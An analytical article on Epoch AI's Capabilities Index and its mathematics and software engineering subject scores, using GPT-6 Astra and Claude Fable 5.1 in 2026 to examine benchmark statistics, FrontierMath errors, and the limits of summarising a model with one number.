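Epoch AI still describes this as an observation from the time of the launch, but the two rates still seem to match. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes 4.3 months. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's results for 18 leading models, finds that time horizons double roughly every four months. Its broadest measure gives a doubling time of about 130 days, which is also 4.3 months.

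This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Two averages can agree while individual models depart from the relation, so inferring Astra's time horizon from its ECI would be risky. The two measures are also not independent, since METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

### Selective reporting and training for the tests

Epoch protects against selective reporting mainly by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards to the companies' figures. This protection is stronger than it first appears because most of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores are old ones, such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which Epoch added to cover easier levels of difficulty. They are of little use for judging which of two models is better in late 2026.

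Selective reporting should therefore have had little effect on the order of Astra and Fable 5.1. It is a bigger concern for 2023 models, whose scores depend more on these older tests, and so for comparisons across the whole scale.

Companies can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them much better at anything else. Independent testing doesn't correct for this, because the tester will get the same inflated score. Epoch admits that the index can overestimate some models for this reason. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively, so the real gap between open and closed models may be larger than the index shows.

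Combining many benchmarks gives some protection, because a company would have to inflate several scores to change the total much. Suppose a model's ECI depends on ten equally informative benchmarks, and special training raises its score on one of them from 60% to 88%. If that benchmark has as shallow a curve as WeirdML, the increase corresponds to 20 points on the index, but the benchmark has only about a tenth of the influence, so the model's ECI would rise by roughly two points. Smaller distortions on several benchmarks could have the same effect. But the hardest benchmarks largely determine the scores at the top of the index, and the fewer of them there are, the less special training it takes to gain two points.

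## May 2026: separate scores for mathematics and software engineering

Two models with the same ECI can be good at different things. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch said it was working on a way for users to choose their own benchmarks, for instance to give more weight to coding. By May 2026, users could do this in Epoch's online Domain-specific ECI Explorer, which also has ready-made scores for mathematics (Math-ECI) and software engineering (SWE-ECI).

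### How Epoch calculates a subject score

A Math-ECI requires no new tests because it uses only mathematics benchmarks already in the general index. Epoch AI explains that it holds fixed the difficulty and slope that the general fit estimated for each benchmark, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the mathematics scores.

For this second estimate Epoch still uses least squares, the method that it has since replaced in the general index. A computer looks for the capabilities that make this total as small as possible:

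Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × [Σ (slope² + difficulty²) + Σ capability²]

The first part is the sum of squared errors from the original fit, taken only over the mathematics scores. The second part is the small penalty on large values, where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. The slopes and difficulties are fixed here, so their part of the penalty is constant and only the capabilities can change.

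Finally, Epoch rescales the results to the general index's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Rescaling can widen or narrow the gaps between models, but it can't change their order within a subject.

The 90% intervals account for two sources of error. Epoch's estimates of the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes may be wrong, so it takes these values from about 1,000 draws of the general fit. A model may also have done unusually well or badly on the few benchmarks it was tested on, so for every draw Epoch makes ten random resamples of each model's mathematics results. Each resample has as many results as the original, but some can be repeated and others left out. Epoch estimates the model's capability again for each resample, so the interval is based on about 10,000 values per model.

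This works less well when a model has very few results. Epoch requires at least two benchmarks in a subject, compared with four for the general score, and has since added a condition about how high or low those scores can be. Suppose a model has two mathematics results, one typical of a capability of 150 and the other of 160. About a quarter of the resamples will contain only the first result, a quarter only the second, and half both, so the interval will be at least ten points wide. If both results happen to correspond to 155 instead, resampling adds almost nothing to the interval, even though the two tests are hardly more informative than before. A narrow interval based on two or three benchmarks can therefore be due to chance.

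### One model with three scores

An invented example shows how the same results can produce three different scores. A model is tested on two mathematics benchmarks and two software benchmarks, all with a slope of 0.1. The example leaves out the penalty and the final rescaling to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | The model's score | Expected score at a capability of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
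| Mathematics A | 155 | 73% | 62% |
| Mathematics B | 165 | 50% | 38% |
| Software A | 155 | 50% | 62% |
| Software B | 165 | 27% | 38% |

With all four results, the best estimate of the model's capability is 160. The model scores 11 or 12 percentage points higher than that estimate predicts on each mathematics test and 11 or 12 lower on each software test, so raising the estimate would improve the fit for mathematics and worsen it for software. Using only the mathematics results would give a Math-ECI of 165, which predicts the scores of 73% and 50% exactly. The software results alone fit a capability of 155.

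The mathematics results also count towards the general score, so the model's Math-ECI is only five points above its general score even though its results in the two subjects are ten points apart. For the same reason, the four-point gap between Astra's Math-ECI and its general score understates how far its mathematics results are ahead of its other results.

The general score also depends on the mix of subjects. If the example had two more mathematics benchmarks just like the first two, and the model scored the same on them, its general score would rise from 160 to about 162, even though the model would be no better at anything. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in September was also two points, so a somewhat different balance of mathematics and software in the index could have tied the two models.

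### The benchmarks in each subject

Epoch assigns benchmarks to subjects in its online benchmark hub. The table sorts the clearest cases among the index's 59 benchmarks by what they test.

| Subject | Benchmark | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Primary-school word problems |
| Mathematics | MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a collection from school competitions |
| Mathematics | OTIS Mock AIME 2024–2025 | Practice problems for a competition for strong secondary-school students |
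| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Very hard problems written by mathematicians |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level problems |
| Mathematics | ProofBench | Mathematical proofs |
| Software engineering | Aider Polyglot | Programming exercises in several languages |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real open-source programs |
| Software engineering | GSO | Making existing programs run faster |
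| Software engineering | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Jobs at a computer's command line |
| Software engineering | MirrorCode | Rebuilding whole programs from scratch |
| Software engineering | DeepSWE and FrontierCode | Other software engineering and coding tasks |

Some benchmarks could reasonably be either counted as software engineering or left out. WeirdML requires models to write programs, but the programs have to solve machine-learning problems. METR's time horizons rely heavily on software tasks but also include other kinds. A SWE-ECI that included these two could rank models differently from one that left them out. More generally, *A benchmark is a sensor* argues that a benchmark score usually depends on several capabilities. Its example is SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark on which scores depend mostly on a model's ability to work on code by itself, but also somewhat on its mathematical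 ability.

The easier mathematics tests, such as GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI describes MATH Level 5 as close to saturation and warns that many models have trained on material that may overlap with it. A leading model's Math-ECI in 2026 therefore depends mostly on FrontierMath and ProofBench.

Epoch adjusts old FrontierMath scores to account for faulty questions, which made up 43% of the problems in the first three tiers and 40% of those in Tier 4. If a model has scores on both the old and the new version, only the new score counts.

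The two subjects also differ in who runs the tests. In mathematics, Epoch itself runs FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, using the same settings for each model as far as possible. It runs most models 16 times on OTIS Mock AIME and eight times on MATH Level 5, which reduces the effect of chance. In software engineering, Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified and MirrorCode, but takes results for Aider Polyglot, GSO, Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and FrontierCode from outside leaderboards. Programming results depend a good deal on the harness, so a three-point gap in SWE-ECI is probably less trustworthy than the same gap in Math-ECI, if the number of tests is similar.

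The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for its Cyber ECI, Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitted everything with the older least-squares method before estimating the subject scores. As a result, some models, such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

### How to read a subject score

Astra's Math-ECI means that it performed in mathematics as a model with a general ECI of 170 would. No such model existed in September 2026, so the comparison relied on extending the benchmarks' curves slightly beyond the models Epoch had used to estimate them.

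Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering compare it with other AI models, not with people, so they don't show that Astra is a better mathematician than programmer. A test's difficulty rating depends on how well AI models do on it, which can be very different from how hard people find it. For example, most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI but close to chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, while many models have the opposite pattern. If all models were brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at programming by human standards, a typical model would still have about the same score in both.

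Subject scores also can't show which field is advancing faster. Suppose models with a general ECI of 150 score 50% on one mathematics benchmark, and a year later models with a general ECI of 164 score 50% on another. The fit will put the two benchmarks' difficulties at 150 and 164. The newer models will then have a Math-ECI of about 164, whether the second benchmark is slightly harder than the first or requires mathematics far beyond the older models. Any faster progress in mathematics is absorbed into the estimates of benchmark difficulty. Epoch AI confirms that the method puts all subjects on the same level as the general index, so their scores rise at the same overall pace.

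Subject scores still show changes relative to other models. If one company's models go from weak to strong at mathematics while the rest stay the same, their Math-ECI will move from below their general ECI to above it. Subject scores are best suited to this kind of comparison, and Epoch soon made one.

### Claude's profile

On 15 May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* compared the subject scores of Anthropic's Claude models with their general scores. It covered every Claude model with results on at least two mathematics and two software benchmarks. In most generations, including the most recent, the models did better on software engineering than expected from their general scores. They did worse than expected on mathematics, but this gap seemed to be shrinking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within one point of their general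 ECI, while earlier models had fallen further short.

A one-point difference in a single model would mean little because each subject has so few benchmarks. The software result is more convincing because it recurred across generations of Claude models. However, these results are not fully independent, since the models were often tested on the same benchmarks and some may have used the same coding tools.

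Less than a month later, Claude Fable 5 did not fit the mathematical half of the pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that in Epoch's tests Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 88% on the new version of Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% there as recently as early 2026. Epoch ran the models in its standard harness at maximum effort, so different tools are unlikely to explain the gap.

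The steeper Tier 4's curve is, the smaller the difference in capability behind this gap. Going from 75% to 88% takes a little over four ECI points on a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, and about eleven on one as shallow as WeirdML's. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points on the general index, so unless Tier 4's curve is even steeper than ARC-AGI's, its lead on these problems was at least as large. This is only one benchmark, and it doesn't show that mathematics had become Fable 5's best subject, but a model with the old Claude weakness would probably have done worse.

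The other half of the pattern still held in September, when Fable 5.1 did better on software engineering than expected from its general score.

### Whether one number is enough

If Claude models have been consistently better at some things than at others, a single capability score per model can't show that difference. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their formula assumes one number can capture what a model can do.

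The assumption is a good approximation. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by how they rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model that ranks highly in mathematics will therefore usually rank highly in coding too.

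Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, and METR's results go back to 2019. Rankings can differ more on benchmarks that cover a shorter period, such as the long-text reading test Fiction.liveBench. High correlations across many years therefore don't show that benchmarks would put competing models released within a day of each other, such as Astra and Fable 5.1, in the same order.

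Some time after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the index's data to see what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

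The first sum accounted for about half the variation. All the main benchmarks had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it amounts to a measure of general capability. The second sum was much smaller. Its largest positive weights were for benchmarks in which models work by themselves on a computer:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Weight in the second sum |
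|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

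At first the pattern looked like skill at independent work combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague at Epoch described it more simply as "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 had the lowest of all. Epoch called the dimension "Claudiness".

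The statistical evidence for it is not strong. Epoch compared the sums with those from random data of the same shape, and the second was on the border of what chance could produce. Epoch also estimated the many missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which may have made the models look more alike than they are or strengthened a pattern that a few of them shared. Chance is a less likely explanation because the models grouped so neatly by company. The later finding about Claude's subject scores also makes it less likely, although the two analyses share much of their data.

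Claudiness also complicates the subject scores, because Epoch's two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are at opposite ends of it. If Epoch fixes their scores at 130 and 150 in each subject, as its description suggests, the scores can't show whether either model is stronger or weaker in that subject. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mathematics results were typical of a general ECI of 128 and GPT-5's of 152. Rescaling would shrink the 24-point gap between them to 20, and a later model with mathematics results typical of 174 would get a Math-ECI of only about 168. An error in this direction would mean that Astra's advantage in mathematics is larger than its scores suggest, but the order of models within each subject would stay the same.

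### Why models improve at many things at once

Epoch described two possible reasons why a single number works so well. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are distinct and have to be improved separately, but companies improve them all at the same time because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

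If abilities are contingent, companies have to pay for improvements on each kind of task separately, and progress will stay broad only while they can afford the data and computing power. Epoch took Claudiness as slight evidence for this view, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and independent work and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch considered the companies' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though such training may also bring improvements elsewhere.

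Fable 5's results in mathematics fit either view. Anthropic may have trained it specifically for mathematics, or its mathematics may have improved along with its other abilities. A benchmark of an unusual task that no model had trained on would better distinguish the two, but outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch published a version of the index with four abilities per model. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and the weighted sum determines the expected score through an S-shaped curve like Epoch's. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a task requires all the abilities, which is perhaps more realistic for some software work, but the calculation did not converge.

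The analysis also included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and placed them on the same scales as the AI models. It identified four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, independent work on long tasks, and answering older types of exam question. The four-ability version was much better than a one-ability version at predicting scores that weren't used to fit it. Some of the improvement probably came from the human groups, whose strengths are very different from those of AI models, so the result doesn't show how much four abilities would help in comparing only AI models.

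The data alone were also too sparse to determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, with about six scores for the average test-taker, and repeated calculations gave different answers. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently from the other six. Epoch's single number doesn't depend on any assumption about model families, which is an advantage for judging whether a new model has improved.

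Subject scores are a reasonable compromise. They show departures from the general score and add few values to estimate, and anyone can see which benchmarks they use. But they rely on difficulties and slopes from a fit that assumes each model has a single ability. Suppose that only models with a special talent for mathematics have taken a new mathematics benchmark, and that each does as well on it as an ordinary model with a general score five points higher. The general fit can't represent that talent, so it will set the benchmark's difficulty five points too low. On that benchmark, the talented models will seem no better at mathematics than at anything else, and an ordinary model that takes it later will seem weak. The risk is greatest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which few models have taken and which matter most for the best models.

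Epoch also chose the subjects itself rather than deriving them from the data. In the version with four abilities, neither mathematics nor software engineering was a separate ability. FrontierMath helped define scientific knowledge and reasoning, along with tests of chemistry and biology. SWE-Bench Pro helped define independent work on long tasks, along with the Remote Labor Index, a set of varied freelance projects. Epoch's Claudiness analysis had also found that Claude's advantage extended beyond code to office work and computer use. A high SWE-ECI may therefore partly reflect an ability to keep a long job on track, which would be just as useful in work without programming.

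## September 2026: the mathematics record

GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index (Math-ECI), but OpenAI instead advertised the model's 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark that Epoch runs. The Tier 4 result probably contributed less to the record than one might expect, because a nearly perfect score gives little information about how capable a model is.

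### How FrontierMath works

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which cover most major branches of modern mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take several days.

The benchmark has 338 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 contains the other 43, which are research-level. Epoch has published two of these as samples and normally scores models on the remaining 41.

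The model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A program then awards one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. Each problem has a limit of one million tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 has to answer in its next message.

The reasoning doesn't affect the mark, so a model that spots a pattern and guesses the right formula gets the same mark as one that could prove it. ProofBench, the other hard mathematics benchmark in the index, tests proofs.

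### The faulty problems

Problems that take experts days to solve are also hard to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes mistakes that Epoch found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One mistake was in the question itself. The other was in the marking program, and after Epoch fixed it, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved that problem.

By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released version 2, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected 12 and removed 7, or 19 of the 48 problems that Epoch had kept private. This matches the 40% error rate that Epoch uses for the old Tier 4 in the index. For the old Tiers 1 to 3, it uses 43%.

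Even a perfect model could have scored only about 60% on the old Tier 4, so Epoch scales old scores up. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six of the 48 problems in the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and its score of 12.5% would become about 21%. Astra scored 97.6% on version 2, so the corrections explain only a small part of the rise.

### The Tier 4 scores

The scores below come from OpenAI. The last column converts each score into a capability using the index's formula, with an illustrative slope of 0.15, about halfway between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

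| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved, out of 41 | Implied capability above Tier 4's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | 24.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | 13.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | 10.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 6.7 points |

OpenAI's table also has 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, in agreement with the 88% that Epoch reported from its own tests in June.

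The index uses Epoch's own FrontierMath runs rather than the companies' figures. The two have sometimes differed widely. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two results for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, whereas Epoch got 11% with its own harness.

The score of 170 can't come from Tier 4 alone, because Epoch requires results on at least two mathematics benchmarks. The most likely other sources are Tiers 1 to 3 and ProofBench.

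### What one more mistake would change

Reversing the index's formula gives the capability that a single test implies:

capability = difficulty + ln(right answers / wrong answers) / slope

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For Astra, ln(40/1) is 3.69, and dividing by 0.15 gives 24.6 points above Tier 4's difficulty. If Astra had missed two problems instead of one, the logarithm would have been ln(39/2), or 2.97, and the result 19.8 points. One more mistake would have lowered the result by almost five points, more than twice Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on the general index. In the middle of the range, going from 21 right answers to 20 lowers the result by only 0.65 points.

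The number of mistakes could easily change by luck. If Astra had a 40 in 41 chance of solving each problem, it would get a perfect score on a second run about 36% of the time, make one mistake 37% of the time, and make two or more the rest of the time.

Even Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is less solid on this test than ten percentage points suggest. If Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 solved, it solved only four more. With two equally capable models, four such differences would all favour the same model one time in eight by chance.

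Math-ECI is much less sensitive to a single mistake than this calculation suggests. Epoch still calculates it by least squares, which measures the gap between predicted and actual scores in percentage points. With a slope of 0.15, one ECI point changes the predicted score by 3.75 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 0.36 at Astra's level.

Suppose, for example, that a model has results on two tests, both with a slope of 0.15. It solves 40 of 41 problems on the first, which by itself implies a capability of 175, and scores 60% on the second, which implies 165. The best fit to both results is 165.7, well below the midpoint of 170. At 165.7 the formula predicts 91% on the first test and 62% on the second, and any further rise would add more error on the second test than it removed on the first. If the model had missed two problems on the first test instead of one, the estimate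 from that test alone would fall by almost five points, but the best fit to both would fall by only 0.2, to 165.5.

Astra's 170 therefore probably depends more on mathematics benchmarks where it still made a fair number of mistakes than on the 98% in OpenAI's announcement, so a lucky answer should have little effect on it. But Tier 4 can no longer measure much improvement in Astra or its successors. If Astra were 20 points more capable, its expected gain would be less than one additional problem.

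The general index discounts near-perfect scores less. Its Bayesian calculation assumes that results scatter less near the top of the curve, so a score like Astra's has roughly a tenth of the influence it would have in the middle of the curve, compared with about a hundredth under least squares. Either influence is small enough to explain why Epoch no longer counts near-perfect scores when deciding whether a model has enough results.

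### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20.

A company with the solutions could train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the held-out problems make it possible to check for this. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of which were held-out, although held-out problems made up only 42% of the set. Eight problems are too few for a strong test, but the result gives no sign that access to the solutions helped.

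The check is much stronger for Astra. Version 2 dropped seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the held-out ones should remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 of those. The published scores also seem to cover the held-out problems, since 97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2% all match whole numbers of problems out of 41, the full private set. Memorised solutions can't explain Astra's result unless Epoch gave OpenAI more problems when it corrected the benchmark.

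OpenAI could still benefit from access by using its 28 problems to find out which training methods work on questions of this kind. Held-out questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal that advantage. Fable 5.1 solved 36 problems without that access, so a model doesn't need it to do well. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether access helped Astra solve an extra problem or two.

### Gaps between prime numbers

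Every FrontierMath problem has an answer its author already knows. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also published two results on open questions about the gaps between prime numbers.

The first is related to the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13. Mathematicians have proved weaker versions, in which infinitely many pairs differ by at most some larger number. Yitang Zhang proved the first of these in 2013, with a limit of 70 million. James Maynard soon reduced the limit to 600, and Polymath, an online collaboration, lowered it to 246 in 2014.

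The limit stayed there for twelve years. Then Stadlmann (2026) proved a limit of 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*, and Astra proved one of 186.

These proofs use a pattern of distances, such as 0, 2, 6. The pattern must not force one of its numbers to be a multiple of some small prime. For example, 0, 2, 4 doesn't work because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. The mathematician slides the pattern along the number line and gives each position a weight, with more weight where primes are likely. If the weighted average number of primes in the pattern is above one, some position must contain at least two primes, no further apart than the pattern's length. Proving this for arbitrarily large numbers gives infinitely many such pairs.

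Shorter patterns contain fewer numbers, so they need better weights. The shortest usable pattern of 50 numbers has length 246 and the shortest of 49 has length 240, so Stadlmann's result is the smallest possible improvement. Astra's 186 corresponds to a pattern of 40 numbers.

The choice of weights depends on how evenly primes are known to fall among the possible remainders after division. Polymath relied on a classical result, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. Stadlmann combined it with newer estimates that cover larger divisors, but only those with many small prime factors. She called her bound of 240 a proof of concept and expected the method to give a lower one with more computing power. Her program could already take days to run, even though she used simpler polynomials than Polymath had.

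Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who worked on the problem with Astra, described the process in an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. He started on 15 August with an internal version of the model, which reached 240 and then, fairly quickly, 188. The last step, to 186, took the most work. Su doesn't consider 186 a major breakthrough, because Astra made fuller use of an existing method rather than removing the main obstacle to proving the twin prime conjecture. Even under a strong unproved assumption about how primes are distributed, the method has only reached 6, and a known limitation of sieves keeps it from reaching 2.

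Others improved on 246 within days. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists a second proof of 240, by GPT-5.6 Sol, a bound of 236 from a researcher who directed several AI systems, and a bound of 212 from a team that used the AI system AxiomProver to produce a formal proof. According to 韩, Anthropic announced 188 just after the 212 came out. The known methods could evidently produce smaller bounds than they had so far. The episode is weak evidence that Astra was ahead in mathematics, because Anthropic's 188 corresponds to a pattern of 41 numbers, only one more than Astra's.

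The computer proof language Lean confirmed Astra's argument for 186, assuming two established estimates and some numerical bounds that OpenAI checked separately. Mackenzie (2026) reported in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* that the result also put OpenAI in another controversy over using AI on big mathematical problems.

Astra's second result concerns unusually large gaps. The average gap between primes near a large number X is about log X, but some gaps are much larger. OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes* proves that, for all sufficiently large X, the largest gap below X is at least

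c × log X × (log₂ X)² × log₄ X / (log₃ X)²

where c is a positive constant, log₂ X means log(log X), and log₃ X and log₄ X continue in the same way. Robert Rankin's bound from more than 80 years ago was the same except that log₂ X was not squared. Later mathematicians, and more recently GPT-5.6 Sol, had improved only the constant and the slower-growing factors, log₃ X and log₄ X. The paper is eight pages long and credits the proof to Astra, and OpenAI published a complete version in Lean.

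### How often Astra solves open problems

Published proofs show what a model can do at its best but not how often it fails. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a month before the launch, OpenAI announced ten results on open problems, with Lean proofs, that an internal version of Astra had produced. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems these were or what the failed attempts cost.

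Epoch has two benchmarks of unsolved problems that show the failures. The older one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, also avoids some of the conflict of interest in the original FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch developed Open Problems independently and is its sole owner, and the research foundation Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot. However, Epoch says OpenAI has bought access to the programs that check the answers, and is the only customer so far to do so.

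The solution to each of the 50 problems is an object, such as a particular graph or polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first success, on a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had failed to settle in several attempts. Epoch groups the problems by how much mathematicians would care about a solution, and this one was in the "moderately interesting" group. Brian planned to write up the solution for publication.

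Astra has also helped solve one of the problems. Credit has become harder to assign as people and models work together. Epoch used to credit the humans unless an AI had worked alone. On 16 September 2026 it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by directing an AI and would probably not have solved without it.

The newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, allows no human help. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked its 68 important and difficult questions from the hundreds that Paul Erdős left unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom required a proof or disproof in Lean and gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, or 3%. Fable 5.1, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none.

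The scores of 98% on Tier 4 and 3% here differ partly because of Lean. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a known theorem the proof relied on.

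When Epoch gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different harnesses, the total rose to five solved problems out of 68, at a cost of over $220,000.

FrontierMath Erdős isn't in the index, and scores of 3% and 0% would add little to it. But the benchmark is better evidence of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics than the four extra answers on Tier 4. Across all its attempts, Astra solved one of its two original problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, never spending more than $271 on a solution, so its two successes are unlikely to be luck. Fable 5.1 had $300 for each of the same two problems and ran out of budget on both.

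## September 2026: the software engineering gap

GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index (SWE-ECI), three points below Claude Fable 5.1, although OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. The index re-estimates a model's capability from coding benchmarks alone. At 14 points a year, the gap equals about eleven weeks of progress.

Astra's general score, by contrast, was two points higher than Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1 scored three points higher in software engineering than in general, while Astra scored two points lower, so the gap comes slightly more from Fable 5.1's strength than from Astra's weakness.

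### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI published these coding results at launch. All are percentages except the last row, which is an index.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
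| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 63.9 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 50.3 | not given |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 | not given | 67.2 | 68.1 |

Astra beats Fable 5.1 on every test for which OpenAI gave both scores, but the older Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Astra on both versions of FrontierCode. On DeepSWE, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was only 0.3 points behind Astra. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI software, noted that Meta had reported 75.4% on the same test for its Muse Spark 1.3 earlier that week. These differences are too small to count much against Astra, but they don't support OpenAI's claim that it is the best model to date. Astra's clear leads are on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on a private test that outsiders can't check.

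The missing score in the last row matters more. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a 70 on its coding index, three points above Astra and higher than every score shown in that row. OpenAI included Fable 5.1's score on Artificial Analysis's general index, so leaving out the coding score looks selective, although it may not have been ready in time.

Fable 5.1's 67.4% on DeepSWE is also a little odd, because it is 2.5 points below the score of Fable 5, the model it replaced, even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as an advance in coding. Vellum relays a criticism from the technology site The New Stack that this figure makes Astra's lead look bigger than it does in other results. New models sometimes get worse at particular tasks, however, and in OpenAI's figures Fable 5.1 also fell slightly on FrontierCode but gained 11 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

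### What the coding tests require

Terminal-Bench gives a model a written instruction and a computer that it controls by typing commands. The tasks go well beyond programming in the narrow sense. In one task from an early version, quoted in Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, the model must read a file of measurements from a graphene sample, fit two peaks in the spectrum, and write their positions and heights to a new file in a set format. A script then checks the result.

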